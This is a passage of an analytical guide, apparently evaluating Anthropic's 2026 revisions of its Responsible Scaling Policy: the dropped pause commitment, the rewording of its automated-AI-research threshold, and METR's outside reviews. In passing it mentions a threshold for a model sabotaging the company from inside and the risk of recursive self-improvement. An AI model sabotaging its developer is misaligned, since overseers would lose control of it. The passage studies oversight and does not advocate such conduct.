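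The only exception based on other developers' conduct was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe very soon, in a case where AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

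Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, as GovAI points out. As worded in version 2.2, the exception allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required an emergency or consultation with governments, and Anthropic had also dropped the promise about finances. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 mentions neither the broader exception nor the dropped promise, although Anthropic presented it as a description of the "most notable changes".

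Much of the commitment was still in place in May 2025. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, and to withdraw a released model or delete its weights if no interim measure was good enough. These detailed rules applied only to ASL-3. For more dangerous models, the general commitment not to train or deploy them without adequate safeguards implied a pause.

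### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now lists its own plans, which it will carry out whatever other companies do, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It will promote the recommendations, but it wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 3.0 turns the higher security standard from a requirement into a recommendation. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research required, at a minimum, security able to stop states from stealing it. Under version 3.0, "a frontier developer" should have security of roughly that strength, which is Level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious research projects on security and central logs of its AI development, which AI would search for threats. A coder would mark this change *looser*, not *moved*, because a recommendation to all frontier developers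 does not bind Anthropic. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment, and GovAI stresses that the company lowered no safeguard already in place.

The remaining pause commitment is in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could double the pace of AI progress. The table compares what the two versions require for such a model if Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards.

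| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches the rivals' overall reduction of risk |
| A close rival with weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No duty to delay |
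| Too little information about rivals | Pause | Anthropic's best judgement |

When Anthropic faces a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation that worries it most, the two versions of the policy differ less than the headlines suggested, because the old exception already let Anthropic lower its requirements. The burden of proof has changed more. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could point to a reckless rival, and now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about where its rivals stand. AI companies rarely publish such evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack it.

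In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly committed not to. This claim is slightly too strong, because Anthropic must still delay if it has a clear lead, but it is correct whenever a rival is close behind.

Anthropic also made a milder promise. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

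The main additions are the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make its contribution look small. The reports also cover models used only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important parts from the public version.

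One of the Roadmap's goals is to find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

### Anthropic's reasons and how new they were

Anthropic's main reason was a *collective action problem*, in which parties acting alone cannot achieve what they could achieve together. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

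The argument for tying safety commitments to what rivals do was available in 2023, when METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies. METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it suggested an exception for that case. Anthropic wrote a much narrower exception and rejected comparisons with other companies' models because they could lead to a "race to the bottom". In February 2026, it cited the same fear of a race as a reason for making some of its commitments depend on rivals' actions.

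Anthropic had changed its estimate of the politics. In its announcement, it said it had hoped governments would see the dangers by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the environment would be like by 2026. But Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had discovered this recently, and said the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws.

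One of those flaws was an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

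This incentive was predictable in 2023, but its strength could be learned only from experience. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its lower threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". This difficulty supports Karnofsky's account, because pressure does the most damage when the answer is a matter of judgement.

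Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and let outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the line. Version 3.0 also leaves some of the pressure in place, because finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to an outside review or a delay.

The newest reason was that the test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments. A pause based on ambiguous results would probably persuade few of them.

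However, ambiguity can also be a reason for caution. When Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the weapons threshold in May 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards. It could do so because those safeguards were ready. Its difficulty was that the next level of safeguards might not be ready.

Anthropic's evidence on that point was thinner. It quoted a 2024 RAND report that called Level 5, the top level of security, "currently not possible". Anthropic had cited the same report in version 2.2, where it called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Level 5 is one level above what Anthropic now recommends to the industry, but it is still relevant because Anthropic had said that automated AI research might need more than its next security standard. Anthropic's announcement gave no estimate of how long Level 4 would take or what it would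 cost. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves in time without a pause or a comparable slowdown. He reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

### Whether the change was wise

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI initially reacted negatively. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also feared other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

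They viewed the change more favorably after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the commitment and add other measures. They preferred this last option, and particularly valued the reporting on internal models. They were also less worried than others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

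This is a good argument for being honest about what the company would do, but it leaves open whether the company should have been willing to pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, so the temptation to play down its own contribution remains. The board and the Trust must approve any Risk Report that does this, which offers some protection. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

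A pause commitment can also change a company's behavior before anyone has to pause. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses, because people across the company knew they had to meet a public standard. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that the embarrassment of missing one is still a strong incentive, though weaker than the threat of having to stop training. He was optimistic about the new approach but not confident that it would work. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspiration will look bad enough to provide the same incentive. Nobody could check who was right on 24 February, because Anthropic had only just published the first Roadmap.

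Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about losing a fixed point at which development has to stop. Without one, he said, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The deepest disagreement is about how other people would respond to a pause. In an invented example, a pause by Anthropic would remove 2 percentage points of catastrophic risk from its own models but add 3 points by letting less careful companies take the lead. These two effects alone would raise the overall risk by 1 point. If there is also a probability *p* that the pause would lead governments or rivals to act, removing another 10 points, then it reduces the overall risk when 2 + 10*p* is greater than 3, so *p* must be above 10%.

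| Chance that others act | Change in overall risk from a pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points higher |
| 10% | No change |
| 20% | 1 point lower |

Karnofsky expected that a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, which implies a low *p*. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have been a credible signal and prompted others to act. Neither side had much evidence, because no leading company had tried pausing. The example also leaves out the effects a commitment has before any pause, including useful pressure to prepare and harmful pressure on risk assessments.

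### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, and nothing it published suggests that it skipped the board's approval. The complaint that it broke a promise therefore depends on how it had described the commitment and how people had reasonably understood it.

Anthropic had described its pause commitment in strong terms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government initiative, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it said that its safety levels implicitly required a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. It also wrote in version 1.0 that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Even in version 3.0, Anthropic described its old commitment as one it had made "without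 regard to" whether other developers did the same. That overstates how firm the commitment was, since the exception depended on what other developers did, but it shows that the critics' reading was understandable.

Employees reinforced this impression. Oliver Habryka, who helps run a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, recalls Anthropic staff telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, but many people who saw such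 replies would have concluded that the conditions were fixed.

Some people probably relied on that impression. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Thomas also called it poor judgement that much of the original text, and many employees' statements, had made the commitments sound far more rigid than they turned out to be. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what or who had made important plans because of it.

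The dates strengthen the complaint. Thomas recalls that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. Yet in May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the "public commitment" still in its opening lines. Staff could discuss a change before the company had decided on it, and Mowshowitz was told that the board had approved this one only very recently. But anyone who relied on the text in those months would have wanted to know that the company was considering replacing it.

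People often judged whether Anthropic had broken a promise differently from whether the change was wise. Habryka thought Anthropic had broken a promise and should answer for it, but also thought the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right given the company's aims. Thomas thought version 3.0 was a substantial improvement but still felt something like grief for the original. Mowshowitz, who is certain that Anthropic broke promises, thanked it for saying so in advance instead of waiting until the rule got in the way. A commenter called aysja objected on both counts, arguing that the new policy was less safe and that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the link between dangerous abilities and a pause.

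Anthropic kept to the terms of its promise but did not meet an expectation that it had encouraged and benefited from. This affects how much people should rely on its next commitment, whether or not the change was wise.

### The seven criteria

The table applies the criteria for telling a reasonable update from erosion to the pause commitment.

| Criterion | Evidence for a reasonable update | Evidence for erosion |
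|---|---|---|
| New information | Ambiguous biology tests; experience of pressure on risk assessments | Anthropic had considered the argument about rivals in 2023 and rejected it |
| Timing | The proposal was about a year old; Anthropic had not declared any higher threshold reached | Leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years |
| Symmetry | Published conditions for delay; stronger safeguards after ambiguous results in 2025 | Uncertainty about rivals now counts against a delay |
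| Replacement | First Risk Report and Roadmap published with the revision | Neither requires a pause |
| Distance | The exception had weakened the commitment since 2024 | A comparison that Anthropic ruled out in 2023 can now justify going ahead |
| Openness | Reasons published on the day, including failures of the old approach | No list of changes in the changelog; no redline; no mention of a pause in the announcement |
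| Checkability | Deadlines for reports and public goals | Outsiders can't check what Anthropic knows about its rivals |

Anthropic started on the change early, which is evidence against a last-minute change to escape a particular test result. It also means that Anthropic dropped the rule before the rule forced a pause, which is more honest than dropping it on the day it would have forced one.

Anthropic's openness was uneven. It explained the collective action problem prominently, in the policy's introduction. But the announcement never uses the word "pause", so someone who read nothing else could have missed the most disputed consequence. The changelog describes eleven changes for version 2.0, which was also a major rewrite, but has only two sentences for version 3.0, one of which refers readers to the announcement. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for version 2.2 and the versions after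 3.0 but not for 3.0, although a redline of a full rewrite would have been hard to use.

The old commitment was harder to check than it seems, which weakens the case for it. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it had never fully defined the safeguards for the higher levels, so an outsider might not have known that a pause was due.

### Verdicts that depend on competition

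For some clauses, the verdict depends on whether a pause by one company would do more good than harm.

| Clause | If a lone pause mostly helps careless rivals | If a lone pause could slow others or bring regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to pause | Reasonable update | Erosion |
| Security against theft by states | Cannot be told from the public record | Erosion |
| Coverage of radiological and nuclear weapons | Cannot be told from the public record | Cannot be told from the public record |
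| Publishing amendments before they take effect | Erosion, but minor | Erosion, but minor |

Someone who thinks a lone pause would mostly help careless rivals can accept the first change even though the argument for it was old, since a company may take more than two years to admit that it adopted a bad rule. They still have to explain why the exception in version 2.2 was not enough. Karnofsky answered that staff could not work towards two incompatible plans, and that using the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies to drop inconvenient commitments.

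Someone who thinks a pause could slow other developers or lead to regulation will think Anthropic lost something valuable by giving up the commitment. They will also see the Risk Reports as a poor replacement, because a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release will attract less attention than a pause would.

Security is different because the fear of careless rivals is also a reason to stop them from stealing models. If a state stole one, Anthropic's caution would achieve little. The verdict therefore also depends on how much delay Level 4 security would have required and whether Anthropic could have promised something less demanding, such as a minimum amount of security spending.

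Competition is irrelevant to the last two clauses. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without giving a reason, as GovAI noticed. It might have had a good reason, such as a finding that models add little to those dangers. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to publish a new text before any change took effect. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect and changed the rule to allow this. The loss of advance notice is minor, but Anthropic neither explained the change nor replaced the notice.

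A reviewer who is unsure about competition cannot tell from the public record whether the pause commitment itself should have been removed. Board papers would help by showing whether anyone proposed a narrower change, such as letting outsiders judge the thresholds. But even a director who had read every document would have had to guess how governments and rivals would react.

### The release pause of November 2026

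On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It later used some of that freedom. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

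Anthropic's chief executive still defended the thinking behind the February revision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wrote that development now had to slow enough for companies to handle it safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation that included limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

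The pause is evidence about Anthropic's character. Some critics of the revision had predicted that, without a binding commitment, the company would release its models almost regardless of the risk. Mowshowitz, one of them, promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In early December the pause was only days old, so it did not yet meet his condition.

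The pause is much weaker evidence about the February decision. A company can drop a useful rule and later choose to do what the rule would have required. The old commitment also covered training, while this pause covers only general release, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time. Releasing a dangerous model in November would not have shown that the revision was erosion either, because the old exception might have allowed it.

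Williams and Freund wrote in the spring that if regulation was the only way to solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. Amodei's proposals partly answer that complaint. A reviewer of Anthropic's next revision can give the company credit for them, but he had not yet made them on 24 February.

The pause may also provide some evidence on the question that divided people in February. Anthropic's argument will look stronger if rivals use the pause to take its customers and release riskier models, while the case for a firm commitment will look stronger if some rivals slow down or governments act. But the political climate had changed by November, so a pause that worked then might have failed in February.

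## The redefinition of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

Version 3.0 left Anthropic with a duty to delay only for "highly capable" models, and only in two situations. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, so when the duty can apply depends on the wording of that threshold. Anthropic rewrote it in April 2026 and again in July. In November it announced in a share prospectus that it had met the July version, which makes the July revision hard to judge fairly.

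### Five wordings

The threshold is about a feedback loop. If AI systems do much of the work of AI research, they may help build better systems, which then speed up the research further. The other dangers the policy covers could then appear too quickly for anyone to prepare. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on the texts of the 2026 versions.

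| Version | Date | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Systems that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research. Higher level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or progress at double the rate expected without AI's help |
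| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help |

In February Anthropic dropped the lower of its two 2025 levels, shortly after reporting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached it. A separate threshold took over part of the concern behind that level, that a model might sabotage the company from inside, but the policy no longer had an early warning for automated research itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it "may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds or ones easier to measure, but it had not added one by July.

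Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) replaced the fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024 with a hypothetical one, the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. This made the threshold easier to cross if progress without AI's help would now be slower than in those years, and harder if it would be faster. The test about replacing staff added another, very demanding way to cross it. The April change is probably best coded as *unclear*. Anthropic called the whole revision "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

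The July revision added the comparison with past progress to the test for acceleration and raised the standard for predicting further acceleration. The April text required only that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while the July text requires that this "seems likely". Both versions also require it to be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a speed-up that came only from buying more chips would not count.

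The July text keeps every April condition and makes the test stricter, so any acceleration that meets the July wording also meets the April wording, but not the reverse. The code is *looser* because Anthropic's duties now begin in fewer cases.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If a company uses three times as much computing power in a normal year and its methods become three times as efficient, its training becomes nine times as effective. Two normal years would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

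Anthropic also warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that faster researchers improve the methods but do not by themselves add computing power. In Anthropic's example, better methods would have to supply a 27-fold gain in one year instead of a threefold one, equal to three normal years of improvement. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

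The next table applies that model to Anthropic's example.

| Speed-up of researchers | Yearly gain from methods | Total yearly gain | Normal years of progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| 2× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| 8× | 22× | 67× | 1.9 |
| 9× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be closer to tenfold, because good ideas become harder to find as research goes faster, but is very uncertain about this.

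### Where the April and July wordings disagree

Anthropic said it revised the threshold because discussions had raised the question of whether the company would cross it if overall progress were constant or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, because there could be strong grounds for expecting such a trend to continue rather than accelerate.

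Under the April wording, the answer could easily have been yes. In an invented example, progress before AI helped much was ninefold a year, both on average from 2018 to 2024 and at its fastest. A chip shortage and a lack of easy ideas would now cut it to threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Two years at the slower rate would also give a ninefold gain (3 × 3), so AI has doubled the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect, which is enough for the April test. The July test also requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), far more than the company has achieved.

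The table assumes that each version's other conditions hold.

| Yearly gain without AI's help | Yearly gain with it | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 81× | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 3× | 9× | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3× | 27× | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 27× | 81× | Arguable | Not crossed | Not crossed |

In the last row, a boom in chip supplies has already raised the expected gain to 27-fold, so the April test would require a 729-fold gain (27 × 27). The February answer is arguable because progress is fast by the standards of 2018 to 2024, but the model caused only part of it.

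The July and February wordings lead to the same result when AI merely offsets a slowdown. Anthropic therefore loosened its April text by partly restoring an older idea, that progress must be fast by historical standards. The bar is probably somewhat higher than in February, though, because Anthropic now uses the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, whereas it previously referred to a whole period.

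### The July revision on its decision date

A reviewer on 8 July could assess Anthropic's reason without test results, because it concerns the threshold's purpose. Anthropic wanted to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. If progress is no faster than before, governments and companies have as much time to prepare as they would have expected.

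The argument is weaker if the slowdown is temporary. Suppose the chip shortage in the invented example ends and the expected gain returns to ninefold. If AI still doubles the rate, progress jumps from ninefold to 81-fold a year. The April wording would have given a warning while the shortage lasted. The July wording covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so it might have given a warning too, but only if the company foresaw the end of the shortage.

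The public evidence was compatible with Anthropic being either far from the threshold or close to it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, according to Tom's Hardware. On the day of the revision, METR published a note arguing that AI had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. In the simple model, a twofold speed-up gives only 1.2 normal years of progress in a year, while an eightfold speed-up gives 1.9.

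Anthropic also had to publish its next Risk Report by late August, within six months of the first, which came out on 24 February. In each report, it has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. Outsiders were likely to examine the answer closely, because METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic was changing the test within weeks of having to publish a result, which would be suspicious in a clinical trial. There is also an innocent explanation, since people drafting a report are likely to notice an ambiguous definition.

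The threshold now excludes fast progress that comes mainly from extra chips and a large contribution from AI that only offsets a slowdown. Both exclusions make the threshold less likely to be crossed. Anthropic could have kept the April wording as a lower threshold with lighter duties and used the July wording for the full duties. The policy still had a sentence about adding earlier thresholds just below the words Anthropic was revising, so the people responsible almost certainly knew of this option.

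The July text is easier to check than the April one in one respect. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, but companies and outside researchers have measured past progress. If progress without AI would be no faster than its past best, then doubling that past rate means at least doubling the rate without AI, and a reviewer can focus on what is measurable. However, Anthropic did not say in the policy how it would measure "aggregate capabilities" or what the past rate was. Anthropic also judges for itself what is "plausible" and "substantially attributable" to automation. An outsider might be able to show that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but could hardly show that it had.

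Anthropic was open about the main change. It listed the change first in the changelog and explained it more fully than it had many earlier revisions. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But it did not mention the switch from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead".

The two changes deserve separate verdicts. On 8 July, the verdict on the added comparison with past progress would have been *cannot be told from the public record*, leaning towards a reasonable update, because the argument for it is fairly good and it moved the text back towards the February version. The switch to "seems likely" leans towards erosion, though probably a small one. Anthropic's reason applies to cases where progress is constant, but this switch also makes the threshold harder to meet when progress really has doubled. The most useful question to ask Anthropic that day was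 whether any internal estimate showed that the company met, or was about to meet, the threshold as worded in April.

### What came out between August and November

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. That 30-day gap is the maximum that version 3.4 had just introduced. Under version 3.0, the report would have had to cover every model that was public on the day of publication.

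*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the finding that research was accelerating, but "by less than a factor of 2". Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic said it was less confident than before about Model 2, an unreleased system, because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured improvements.

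Zinner quotes another passage that bears directly on the July revision. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but it believed that its models had since been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". This seems to mean that progress would have slowed again without AI, which is close to the situation Anthropic had described when it explained the new wording. The question may therefore have come from the company's own data rather than from an abstract discussion. The 2025 speed-up could also have raised the historical baseline. If it lasted for three generations of models and owed little to AI, it would itself be the fastest sustained progress on record, and Anthropic would have to double that rate as well.

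On 5 November METR published its review of the August report together with a broader assessment. Zinner reports that in the review METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private version of the report, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, 1.97 normal years of progress would be a 76-fold gain, compared with the 81-fold gain that counts as a doubling. METR called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

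The public and private versions also differed in tone, and the public report did not show how close Anthropic's estimate was to a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

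The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a later period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the July threshold.

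Anthropic stated its own conclusion in the prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner reports that the wording changed over two weeks. Anthropic first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic could have waited for test results to confirm the trend, and it deserves some credit from critics for acting on a forecast. But the public could not see the forecast, because predictions about future models were among the material METR listed as redacted.

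The determination also exposed a gap in the policy, because Anthropic can meet the threshold before it has any "highly capable" model. The day before, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since acceleration is a property of the company's research, while "highly capable" describes a model. The duty to delay covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it might already apply under certain competitive conditions. The duty to obtain an outside review applies only once a Risk Report covers a highly capable model. The gap had existed since April, when Anthropic first tied the threshold to the pace of progress, and a reviewer could have pointed it out in July.

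### Rejudging July in November

Some well-informed people had not predicted that Anthropic would cross its threshold in November. The crossing can look predictable in hindsight because Anthropic had changed the threshold in July and stayed just short of it in August. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz described METR's result as "what has been obviously happening". He says he had changed his own view long before, and his earlier posts would show how much.

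A reviewer can keep hindsight out of the verdict by asking whether someone could have given each later item to an Anthropic director on 8 July.

| Later evidence | Available inside Anthropic on 8 July? | Use in judging the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements behind the August report | Probably most of them, since the report covers the period to 15 July | Counts, once the reviewer knows the dates |
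| Private statement that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible | Only if staff already thought so | Counts if an earlier draft or message contains it |
| METR's figure of 1.97 | Not the calculation, but perhaps the numbers behind it | The numbers count, but METR's conclusion does not |
| METR's estimate for October | No | Does not count |
| Determination of 10 November | No, apart from any forecasts that existed in July | Only those forecasts count |

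The forecasts matter because both the April and July wordings cover a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. If a June forecast showed progress doubling by the end of the year, Anthropic may already have met the April wording before replacing it.

The measurements make the timing look worse than it did on 8 July, because by one of its own indicators Anthropic was within 2% of a doubling only a week after the revision. If the people who revised the threshold had seen that indicator, they knew that the exact wording could determine whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. But they may not have seen it, or may not yet have understood it. Zinner notes that on 2 November Anthropic added to its prospectus that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until after it happened. That would be consistent with Anthropic having the data in July but not yet understanding what they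 meant.

The figure of 1.97 also doesn't show that Anthropic had met the April wording, which uses a different baseline: the rate expected without AI's help. That rate may be higher or lower than past rates. METR's researchers were asking about the new threshold, which was in force on 15 July. They could help settle the matter by applying the April wording to the same private data.

The November determination means that the July revision can have postponed the declaration of a crossing by about four months at most. Any acceleration that meets the July wording also meets the April wording, so Anthropic would have had to declare a crossing by 10 November under either text. This limit would be no defence, though, if Anthropic had known in July that it was avoiding a crossing.

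With the July measurements included, the verdict on the added comparison is still *cannot be told from the public record*, but it no longer leans towards a reasonable update. The most useful evidence would be the dates when Anthropic first calculated a factor close to two and when someone first proposed the new wording. The revision was probably the clarification that Anthropic described if the proposal came before the calculation. If the drafters already knew about the calculation, they chose the wording when they could see which answer it would give.

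## Recording a judgement so that it can be checked later

Zvi Mowshowitz's posts are public and dated, so anyone can check his claim that he expected faster AI research long before METR's November findings. A reviewer who judged Anthropic's July revision only in conversation has no such record, and the experiments on hindsight suggest the reviewer will remember being closer to the truth than they were. The reviewer can avoid this by writing down the verdict before the outcome is known, along with forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

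### What to write down

A recorded judgement should include a date, the exact clause it covers, and a verdict that the change is a reasonable update, an erosion, or impossible to classify from the public record. It should also include the reasons for the verdict and the evidence that would change it, such as a draft showing that the company proposed the new wording before it saw its test results. It should end with forecasts, each with a probability, a deadline and a source that will settle it.

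Published opinions about safety policies often come close to being checkable predictions but can't be scored. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, the writer expected that small-scale misuse would happen, and that people would notice it, before any large-scale misuse. The writer also thought the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounded "extremely high". OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached that threshold. This doesn't show that the writer was wrong, because models can reach a high threshold if they improve fast enough, and the post gave no date or probability.

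Reviewers who can publish their statement should do so straight away. Employees and directors often can't, but they may be able to publish a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. The hash reveals practically nothing about the text, but changing a single letter produces a different hash. If the reviewer later releases the statement, others can confirm that it is the original. A reviewer who changes their mind should add a dated note and leave the old text unchanged.

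### Scoring the forecasts

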